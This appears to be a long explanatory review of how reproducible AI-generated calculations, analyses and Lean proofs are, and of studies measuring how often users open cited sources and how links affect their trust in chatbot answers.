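In 2022, two research teams proposed that language models should write programs instead of doing arithmetic in words, because they had noticed that models often set a problem up correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues had the model turn a word problem into a short Python program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, applied much the same method to questions about mathematics and finance. When Gao and colleagues replaced the small numbers in school problems with very large ones, a model that reasoned in words lost most of its accuracy,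 while the same model lost much less if it wrote programs.

Both teams wanted more accurate answers, but their method also produces a program that other people can run. Python follows fixed rules, so the library calculation gives 0.12 on any working computer.

A model's text is harder to reproduce than a calculation. The software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same question can lead to a different sentence or a different program. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but outputs can still vary, as Cui and Alexander (2026) point out in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. One reason is that servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can affect how the hardware rounds numbers. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost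 equally probable tokens the software picks. The company may also have replaced the model since the first run. The user can therefore repeat the calculation, but usually can't repeat how the model chose it.

### What a re-run needs

To re-run the calculation behind the library's 12%, the user needs only the expression. The user would need much more to re-run an analysis in which the model downloaded a table of monthly loans from every branch, filled the gaps with estimates and fitted a trend.

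| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| All the code, including the data cleaning | The user has to guess how the model filled the gaps |
| A snapshot of the data | The library corrects the table and the totals change |
| The version of every package | A newer package changes a default setting or drops a function |
| The random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers | Estimates that rely on random draws differ slightly each time |
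| The environment, such as the operating system and the Python version | The program stops with an error or reads dates in the wrong order |

A project can need more packages than it declares. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a project that declares only pandas, a Python package for working with tables. Installing pandas also installs five packages it depends on. If the user has a version number only for pandas, the other five may be newer at the next installation.

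A live search or a query to a changing database is harder to re-run because the underlying data can change between runs. If a branch enters some loans late, a query that returned 53,984 in March might return 54,102 in April, which would change the calculated increase to 12.2%. Some databases can answer a query as of an earlier date, but a web search engine generally can't show its results from last month. Re-running a tool call can also repeat its effects, such as sending an email a second time.

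Replay avoids these problems because the software repeats the run from stored tool results instead of calling the tools again. Hu and colleagues timed replays and re-runs for their combined record of claim, source and run. A replay took 1.31 milliseconds and a re-run took 16.88 seconds, almost 13,000 times as long. In their basic test of 128 records, the re-runs matched the originals, but the sources came from a fixed local collection of documents and couldn't change between runs.

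Replay shows what the model received and whether the stored pieces are still consistent with each other. If the tool returned a wrong number the first time, replay will return it again. For an analysis of web data, the most practical option is probably to store the pages and re-run only the code. Basu also suggests re-running calculations when an agent works on its own and the runtime can't issue a receipt for each call.

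### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose the user re-runs the library calculation on another computer. The code takes 48,200 for 2023 and 53,984 for 2024, and again returns 12.0%.

Now suppose the model's code had taken the 2023 figure from the wrong column, which lists books in stock, and read 46,000. The increase is then (53,984 − 46,000) / 46,000, or 17.4%, and every re-run gives the same result. The match shows that this code and these inputs produce the reported figure, so the model did not make it up. But it doesn't show whether 46,000 was the right input, or whether a percentage change between two years was a sensible way to answer the question.

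Programmers often look for faults with unit tests, which run a piece of code on an input with a known correct output. A test might give the formula 100 and 112 and expect 12%. The formula would pass even if the program read the wrong column, because the formula itself is correct. The test has to cover the code that reads the table to find the fault. It could supply a small table with 100 loans and 90 books in stock and check that the program picks 100. If the model writes the test, the test may contain the same mistake about the column headings.

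An independent recomputation starts from the question and the annual report, without the first program. If a second person or another model gets 12.0% instead of 17.4%, the disagreement is a reason to check the table again. The second attempt must take its figures from the report, because someone who copies 46,000 from the first program will also get 17.4%. Even then, two people can make the same mistake if the column has a misleading heading.

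The quickest check here is to compare the inputs with known totals. The previous year's report gives 48,200 loans for 2023, and the figures for the individual branches should add up to the same total. A user can see without reading any code that 46,000 doesn't match. This check and the unit test would both miss the problem raised by the footnote about e-book loans, since both totals are correct as printed. Someone recomputing the result independently would catch it only if they read the footnote.

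### Does the code run on another machine?

Many of the programs that models write fail before they can give any answer. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 programming tasks to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini agent. The prompt asked for complete code and a full list of packages, and stressed that the result had to be reproducible. The researchers tried to run each project on a machine reset each time to the same 91 basic packages. They installed the packages the agent had listed, without fixing anything.

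Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java. Missing packages, the focus of the study, caused only 10 of the 95 failures. In 50 cases the code had a bug, such as a wrong file path, and 16 projects were too malformed to process. The failures also include 14 projects that ran but needed an outside service such as a database.

Some of the paper's other numbers contradict each other. It reports that projects used on average 13.5 times as many packages as the agent had declared. It gives this multiplier for Python as 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another, and for JavaScript as 1.0 and 9.7. The success counts are consistent, both by agent and by language.

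Vangala and Malik's follow-up used 50 tasks in four languages. When a project failed, the researchers gave the agent the error message and let it correct its work, up to ten times. On the first attempt, success ranged from 18% for Claude Code in Java to 96% for Claude Code in JavaScript. After repairs, it was 94–100% for every agent and language. Many of the early failures came from assumptions about the machine. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts relied on a system library that the clean machine didn't have, and the agent repaired all 28 after seeing the error. This suggests that a developer who wants code that others can run should let the agent test it on a clean machine first.

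The two studies reported very different success rates for individual agents. Claude Code's first-attempt success rate in Java was 80% in the first study and 18% in the second, and Gemini's in Python was 100% in the first and 32% in the second. The studies used different tasks and prompts, and the second study's prompt asked for exact versions of all packages, including indirect ones. Neither set of rates is a good guide to how often an agent will succeed on other tasks.

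Claude Code also did every task three times from a fresh start, and it never declared the same set of packages in all three runs. On average, its lists for the same task shared between 7% and 14% of their packages, depending on the language. So a company that has checked one version's packages for security has to check again when the agent writes the program from scratch.

Both studies count a project as successful if it runs without an error, so the program that reads 46,000 would count as a success. They also tested whole software projects, whereas an assistant may run only a few lines of code to answer a question. Those lines have already worked once on the company's machine, so to run them again the user mainly has to recreate the relevant parts of that machine.

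### Asking for the analysis again

A user can also give the model the same question and data again and let it write new code. This tests how much the result depends on choices the model might have made differently.

Cui and Alexander did this with records of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people a department had reappointed, calculate reappointment rates and estimate whether these rose or fell with the number of appointments. The researchers tested six models with two prompt styles and four temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

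The estimates differed even between attempts with the same settings, including at temperature zero. In some attempts the rate rose with the number of appointments, and in others it fell. In most, the relationship was not statistically significant, which agreed with the human analysis, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The differences arose mostly while the models were preparing the data. Some programs left out a file or read the years differently, and others sorted tied records in another order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. A manager might never mention such details when assigning the task.

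That study used one dataset, and the models couldn't see the errors in their code and try again. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used agents that could. Agents built on four models tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, and the researchers told them exactly which quantity to estimate. One dataset came from an earlier study of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, in which 20 of 29 human teams found a significant effect.

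A separate model read the full transcripts of all 4,946 runs, and 67% passed its check for valid methods. Runs that passed still reached opposite conclusions. For a hypothesis about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive.

The agents' instructions also affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that would support it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a larger effect from beliefs alone. In four fields, agents with opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data.

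A re-run can't reveal whether a published analysis was selected from many. Someone could have an agent produce fifty analyses and publish only the one with the most welcome result. Its code would run and its estimate would reproduce exactly. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with the code and data, and to report the range of results from different reasonable analyses.

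Much of the disagreement may come from a single choice in the analysis. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American share fund. For most hypotheses, results were much closer among agents that had made the same choice at one important point. Those agents then carried out the choice in similar ways. A user could look for this choice, ask for the result under each option and decide which option fits the question. Repeating the analysis with a single model may not reveal the choice, because each model tended to favour particular measures. Cui and Alexander recommend several runs with models from at least two companies.

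### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof is the strongest case for running something again, because the computer checks the reasoning itself. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. An author who hasn't proved a step can fill the gap with the word "sorry", which Lean flags. If Lean accepts a proof with no such gaps and no extra axioms, and the kernel works correctly, the formal statement is proved.

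Anyone with the files can repeat this check. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote it, or on how many attempts failed first. In data analysis, by contrast, forty-nine discarded analyses would weaken the evidence from the fiftieth.

However, Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that the library's loans did not fall, and writes that the 2024 total minus the 2023 total is at least zero. If the totals are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), this can be proved for any two totals, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for such numbers. The proof is correct but doesn't show whether loans fell. To notice this, a person has to read the statement and know how Lean defines subtraction.

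Reading the formal statements is far less work than checking a long proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results in a 249-page collection, with complete Lean proofs of all ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The website noze notes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that one file lists the twelve main formal statements and the axioms used. To check whether the Lean version proves the right theorems, a mathematician can start with those twelve statements and the definitions behind them.

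### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection: 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

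A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, claims and a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

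Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worried about the more than half that had no Lean proof, and thought some of those would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had been checked in Lean. Even an expert who trusts Lean completely would therefore have had to read most of the seven proofs line by line. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

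### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they contain different arguments.

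They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, which states correctly that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave a chatbot a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

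In one lemma, the Navier–Stokes paper claims to bound the derivatives of a function up to order m using the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest results in the Lean code need derivatives of that second function up to order m + 5, so Lean has confirmed a weaker bound than the paper's. The pressure estimate in the Lean code also differs from the paper's in both its statement and its proof.

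Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution that differs from the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean is enough to show that the theorem is true once experts have confirmed the formal statement, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger bound in new work still has to check that part of the paper by hand.

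## How often do people open the sources?

Users can ignore the links, tool call records and code they receive. Studies of ordinary users mostly concern links, since browsers can record when someone opens one. The checking rates they report range from 1% to over 40%, partly because a rate can be a share of answers, page visits or people. If ten people each read 20 answers and each opens one link, all of them have opened a source, but only for 5% of the answers.

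### Links in Google's AI summaries

Google places an AI-generated summary with links to sources above many of its search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that people clicked one of these links on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. The data come from 900 US adults who had installed an app that recorded every web address they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced a summary.

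People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries probably account for part of this difference, but Google also shows them more often for questions and long queries, which people may treat differently even without a summary.

The app recorded the addresses people visited but not what was on the screen. To find out what each page had shown, Pew ran every search again in April and stored the summary with up to three of its links. If the next address a person visited matched one of the three, Pew counted a click on the summary. This method misses clicks on a fourth link, clicks on links that had disappeared by April, and clicks by people who looked at something else first and then came back. It may also overcount, because Pew counted a click on the summary even when the same link appeared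 among the ordinary results. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 1%, but these errors would have to be very large for clicking on the summary's links to be common.

The 1% and the 8% are shares of visits, but news reports have presented such figures as shares of people. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that 8% of users who encountered a summary clicked on a traditional link. Pew's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for the links in the summary. About 522 of the 900 people saw at least one summary, averaging around 24 each. If each search led to one visit, 1% is about 126 clicks. A handful of people could have made all of them, but if each came from a different person, 24% of those who saw a summary opened a source at least once that month.

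Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, which PPC Land (2025) dates to 12 May 2025, is much smaller and has the same problem with units. The marketing consultant Kevin Indig and the researcher Eric van Buskirk recorded people in the US as they did eight search tasks and commented aloud. Six of the tasks produced an AI summary. Growth Memo gives the sample as 70 people, but its counts of 42 on phones and 27 on desktop computers add up to 69, the number in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*.

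The reported click rates for links inside the summary are 19% on phones and 7.4% on desktops. Growth Memo describes the first as a share of participants and the second as how often people clicked. However, 8 of 42 people is 19.0% and 2 of 27 is 7.4%, so both are probably shares of participants, which would mean only ten people clicked. Participants saw about 400 summaries in total. If each of the ten clicked once or twice, the rate per summary would be 2.5–5%, much closer to Pew's 1% than the published figures are. The difference between phones and desktops could easily be due to chance.

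Goodwin also warns, in *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, that the sample is too small for broad conclusions. Two companies that sell search marketing sponsored the work. Growth Memo reports that participants scrolled through 30% of the summary at the median and 75% on average. Both figures can't be right, because even if half of the participants stopped at 30% and the rest reached 100%, the average would be only 65%. In *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals*, Indig and Johnson (2025) report that the 37 participants in a follow-up on AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, also rarely clicked through to other sites.

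### People who always look and people who never do

People check answers in other ways besides clicking the supplied links, and Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded these too in *The Decision to Verify*. They recruited 199 people online and gave them six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Every participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, all with working links. Participants could also click a button below the chatbot to open Google's results for the question, ask the chatbot questions, or visit any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

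In all, 82 people consulted ordinary web pages for every question, 63 for none, and the remaining 54 for some. An ordinary page was anything other than an AI tool or an AI summary, including the Google results page. Someone who pressed the button six times and only glanced at the results would therefore count among the 82.

Participants rarely used the links in the chatbot's answers, which accounted for about 1% of their visits to ordinary pages. They opened about 1.7 ordinary pages per answer across 1,194 answers, so they followed a link roughly 20 times, or once every 60 answers. Clicks on Google's AI summary were about as rare in Pew's data. Participants did open at least one ordinary page for about 55% of the answers, but they nearly always started from a new search.

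In a statistical model, whether someone opened an ordinary page varied greatly between people and hardly at all between the six questions. Participants were just as likely to look when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. They were somewhat more likely to look when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest of the factors the researchers measured. A person one standard deviation more trusting than another (a little over one point on a seven-point scale) had about a fifteenth of the odds of opening an ordinary page. Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing trust drives the decision to verify. However, participants answered the trust questions after the task, in which the chatbot had been wrong half the time, so some people probably trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes.

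### Why more visits did not mean better answers

The study found no sign that visiting more ordinary pages helped or hindered participants in answering questions correctly. The estimated effect was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08.

The choice of questions explains much of this. The researchers wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and looked for ones where web sources conflict or only nearly fit the question. One question asks which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia. The chatbot answered Venezuela, which a Wikipedia article also ranks higher. A careful participant who opened that article could become more convinced of the wrong answer. Opening the source should help far more with a figure such as the library's loans, which a single page can confirm or refute.

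The statistical model may also underestimate the benefit. It controls for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot, which they rated after answering. A web page that contradicts the chatbot should raise this rating, so the model could attribute some of the page's benefit to the rating.

Visits to other AI tools and AI summaries were associated with higher accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, Yazan and colleagues found that people who generally opened more of these pages were more accurate, but a person who opened more than usual for a particular question was no more likely to get it right. This casts doubt on their suggestion to verify answers by asking a second AI tool. People who consult several AI tools may be more accurate for other reasons, perhaps because they know more about the tools' weaknesses.

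The experiment is a poor guide to how often people check in everyday life. A search button next to each answer encourages checking, and participants knew that the extension was logging their pages. The researchers also excluded people who had accepted every chatbot answer and finished in under five minutes, and some who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted nothing. This was reasonable quality control, but it removed people who don't check. Most of those who started the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension. However, the log may have undercounted visits, because participants could delete addresses from it or search in a different browser.

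### Judging accuracy without opening the links

Even people asked to judge the accuracy of answers may open few of the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without giving them instructions about references. They logged how often participants clicked on references or hovered over them, which opens a preview in many systems. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicks and 22% for hovers. Participants still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

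It isn't clear whether the 12% is a share of references or of answers. If it is a share of references, participants opened about one per answer, based on the average of 9.5 references that ChatGPT gave in another part of the study. That would be fairly diligent. If it is a share of answers, they opened a reference for only about one answer in eight. The paper calls these rates low and suggests that, combined with high satisfaction, they may indicate a "trust gap". That may be right, but one of the questions was why leaves change colour in the fall, and a student who remembers the answer from school can judge it without a source.

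### What people say they do

Survey answers suggest that people open sources much more often than the Google logs do. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. In June and July 2025, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week. Of those, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

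Survey figures also depend on who is in the denominator. The Decoder reports that in another Reuters Institute survey, covering 27 markets, 4% said they always or often clicked from AI chatbots to original sources. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including the many who don't use chatbots for news, so it doesn't contradict the 33%.

Publishers lose readers when people stop at the answer, so they have commissioned their own research. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* in Press Gazette, describes a UK study by the research company Ipsos for the publishers' body AOP. 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary. The question covers only links to media outlets, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they remember doing.

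For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults who used an AI tool at least once a month about verification in general. In the May 2025 survey, 3.9% said they never verified answers, 1.4% said they always did, and the other 94.7% said they sometimes did.

The most common methods were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other people had said online. Few respondents compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was. The questionnaire asked separately about seven methods, including talking to a friend and talking to an expert. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the answers. If "always" meant always using all seven, the 14 would leave out anyone who opens every source but never asks a friend.

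When asked why they verified answers, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for themselves, and 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing the information on. About 40% were testing the AI's accuracy, and 38.9% said the subject was important or high-stakes. Four in five said they had, at least rarely, received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. Even so, they were close to neutral on average about whether they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise, and about whether they check only when something seems obviously false.

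Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. One said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush, because it meant extra work. Another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Several preferred to see the relevant excerpt next to the answer, so they wouldn't have to search the page for it. The same paper includes an experiment with 5,151 people, but it measured their opinions of an answer, not whether they opened any sources.

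| Study | People | Date | Share of | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 900 US adults | March 2025 | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary | Clicked a link in the summary (log) | 1% |
| Growth Memo | 69 people in the US | Published May 2025 | Probably participants | Clicked a link in the summary (recording) | 7.4% on desktops, 19% on phones |
| Yazan and colleagues | 199 people recruited online | Published 2026 | Participants | Opened ordinary pages for all six questions, or for none (log) | 41% for all, 32% for none |
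| Yazan and colleagues | The same | The same | Ordinary pages visited | Came from the chatbot's links (log) | About 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Published 2026 | Unclear: answers or references | Clicked a reference (log) | At most about 12% |
| Reuters Institute | Adults in six countries who had seen AI search answers | June–July 2025 | People | Say they always or often click | 33% |
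| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US adults who use AI monthly | May 2025 | People | Say they always verify, or never do | 1.4% always, 3.9% never |
| Reeves | UK ChatGPT users | Published July 2026 | People | Say they would click at least one media link | 26% |

### Why logs and surveys disagree

The Reuters Institute's 33% is a share of people and Pew's 1% is a share of visits, but that difference explains only part of the gap. If people who say they "often" click did so half the time, and everyone else never clicked, the rate per visit would still be about 16%. For the two figures to agree, people who say "often" would have to click on a source in fewer than one summary in thirty.

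The surveys and the logs also cover different occasions. Pew's data include every search that produced a summary, even trivial ones. Survey respondents probably think of questions that mattered, which are the ones where people are most likely to look at a source. The Reuters Institute itself warns that people recall their behaviour imperfectly and that self-reports may differ from what they do. Some respondents may also want to seem careful.

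People can also verify an answer without clicking on its sources. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer about a medicine and then asks a pharmacist has verified it, and can truthfully say so to Warren and colleagues, but this check wouldn't appear in a count of clicks.

Yazan and colleagues' study is especially useful here because it has accounts and logs from the same people. After the six questions, participants explained in their own words how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. The researchers sorted the explanations into three groups, and the log of ordinary pages allows a similar division:

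| | Always | Sometimes | Never, or no mention of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' explanations | 33 | 115 | 51 |
| Log of ordinary pages | 82 | 54 | 63 |

The paper argues that participants' explanations fit the logged behaviour because both show three groups, but the sizes of the groups are quite different. Most participants said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the log, almost three quarters either checked every time or never did. Far more people checked every question than claimed to, so the explanations don't simply exaggerate. People seem to describe a sensible rule for when to check, but follow a habit. The comparison is rough because the explanations were short, and a person who didn't mention checking may still have done it.

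None of the logs above comes from everyday use of a chat assistant. Pew recorded everyday use, but only of Google's search page, and the chatbot studies assigned participants tasks.

### What a low rate means

A click doesn't show that the user checked anything, since a log would also record a click from someone who opened the source, saw the title and closed it again. According to The Decoder, 44% of the chatbot users who click through to a source do so to verify facts, so many have other reasons, such as wanting to read more. Those who do want to verify may stop once they see that the page is on the right subject. In Onweller and colleagues' test of research agents, most linked pages were on the right subject, but far fewer supported the claim.

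Users who don't click a source may still have checked the answer in another way. In the Growth Memo study, participants opened a second search result "to be sure" in 38% of sessions with an AI summary, although few clicked the links in the summary. Some users may only need the preview that opens when they hover over a link, and others may know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

Users who check an answer with a new search instead of opening the cited link can discover that the answer is false, and they may find a better source. They usually can't tell that the model attached the wrong link, because they never see the cited page. If almost nobody opens the links, wrong ones can go unreported for a long time, even while many users check the facts.

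### When a check is worth the effort

It would make no sense to check every answer. Suppose the chance that an answer is wrong is *p*, the chance that a check would reveal the error is *d*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer is *L*, and the check costs *c*, all in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the user pays *c* and suffers the loss only if the check misses the error, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check pays if this is the smaller amount, which is the case when

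*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and the effort of checking is equivalent to a loss of 1. The check then saves 0.04 × *L* on average, where *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer. If *L* is 100, the check saves 4 on average and is worth the effort. If *L* is 10, it saves only 0.4, and the user does better to accept the answer and occasionally be wrong. The saving equals the effort when *L* is 25.

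Pew's rate of 1% could be reasonable if nearly all the searches concerned small matters, or worrying if many concerned medicines or money, but we can't tell which from the figure alone. The Growth Memo study found that people read further into summaries on health than into those on promotional codes, and many people in the Warren survey said they check because a subject is important. Both findings suggest that people consider how much they could lose.

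The habits in Yazan and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, because the stakes were the same for every question. By the rule, most of the checking there wasn't worth the time it took. Participants earned £12.50 an hour, plus a bonus of £0.10 per question for accuracy. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so even a perfect check would have gained them £0.05 on average, the pay for about 14 seconds of work. Yet 82 people looked at ordinary pages for all six questions. They may have wanted to do the task well or been curious about the answer, and they didn't know how often the chatbot was wrong.

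Users rarely know *p*, and their guesses can mislead them. In the same experiment, people who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. The chance that a check will reveal an error is just as uncertain. If a question resembles the one about plant biodiversity, and a check reveals only 10% of errors, the loss has to exceed 200 before checking is worthwhile. The rule also leaves out the harm when a misleading page persuades a user to abandon a correct answer. And the person who decides whether to check may not bear the loss, as when an employee saves a minute by pasting an unchecked figure into a report and leaves the risk to its readers.

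Of the four quantities, the effort of checking is the easiest for a developer to change. The interviewees who wanted to see the excerpt next to the answer were asking for an easier check. If the excerpt cuts the effort from 1 to 0.2 and still exposes 80% of errors, the break-even loss falls from 25 to 5, and checking becomes worthwhile for the user who has only 10 at stake.

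## How do links and checking affect trust and accuracy?

Users who never open a link may still take it as a sign that the answer is right. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that a link makes it seem as if the chatbot had done research. If many people react this way, links could cause the overreliance that the WebGPT paper warned about, even though they would also let users find the mistakes.

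Studies of this problem measure either trust or reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people for a rating. Reliance is behaviour, such as giving the system's answer as one's own. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that trust and reliance don't always rise together, because people also rely on a system to save time or work. A higher trust rating therefore doesn't prove that people will make more mistakes.

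### Links raise trust a little

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers without links, while others saw answers with one or five links, shown as bracketed numbers. Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five links was not statistically significant.

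ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers' software searched Google for matching pages, so the links did not influence the answers. The study therefore tests how people react to seeing links, regardless of the chatbot's actual sources.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine set questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. One group saw only the text, and another saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. Links raised trust by 0.09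 points and willingness to share by 0.12 points.

Links raised trust only slightly, by a little under 0.2 standard deviations in Ding and colleagues' study and by less than 0.1 in Li and Aral's. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely ratings vary.

These effects are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Ding and colleagues' analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although they come from only about 300 people, some of whom rate everything highly. Li and Aral's main analysis has a similar weakness, but they also ran a test that avoids it. They reshuffled the assignment of participants to groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the one they observed. This happened in 3% of cases for trust and 4.4% for sharing, so the effects of links are probably real.

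Both experiments took place in March and April 2024, when links under AI answers were still new to many people. About a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used AI search. The effect might have faded since then as people got used to links, but it did not differ significantly between frequent users of AI search and the other participants.

### Do bad links raise trust too?

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 87 of the 197 participants with links got random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions. Ding and colleagues state in the abstract that links raised trust even when they were random, but their estimates support this only weakly. Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no links, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones, which leaves a rise of about 0.13 points for random links. The standard errors of the two estimates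 are about 0.09 each, so the true effect of random links could easily be zero.

It is also odd that answers with random links scored lower at all. Participants saw each link only as a number until they hovered over it, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers with links. The answers whose random links they inspected had an average rating of 7.55, which is too high for so few answers to explain the whole gap. Much of the gap must therefore come from answers on which random and relevant links looked identical, and that part may just be a chance difference between the two groups of people.

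Li and Aral tested bad links by making a second version of the answer to seven of the nine questions, with one link replaced. The replacement was a broken link in five cases and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw the altered version for three of the seven questions. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points and willingness to share by 0.01, but neither change was significant.

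Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but their comparison shows only that one bad link in an answer reduces trust little or not at all. Any other links in the answer were still good, and participants had to click the bad one to notice it. Few can have clicked it, because the group with links made only about one extra click for every three answers, counting every click on the page.

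An accident in the materials is better evidence that bad links can raise trust. When Li and Aral asked Google's AI search about government policy to fight inflation, its answer included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes. One of its sources was an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". They left this question out of their comparison of good and bad links, but participants who saw the answer with its links trusted it significantly more than those who saw only the text. This is one answer out of nine, and links had no significant effect on trust for six of the other eight.

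### Why people trusted checked answers less

Ding and colleagues also report that trust was lower when participants checked the links. They counted moving the mouse over a link's number, which displayed the web address, as a check. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with links (9.77%), and 83 of the 197 participants did it at least once.

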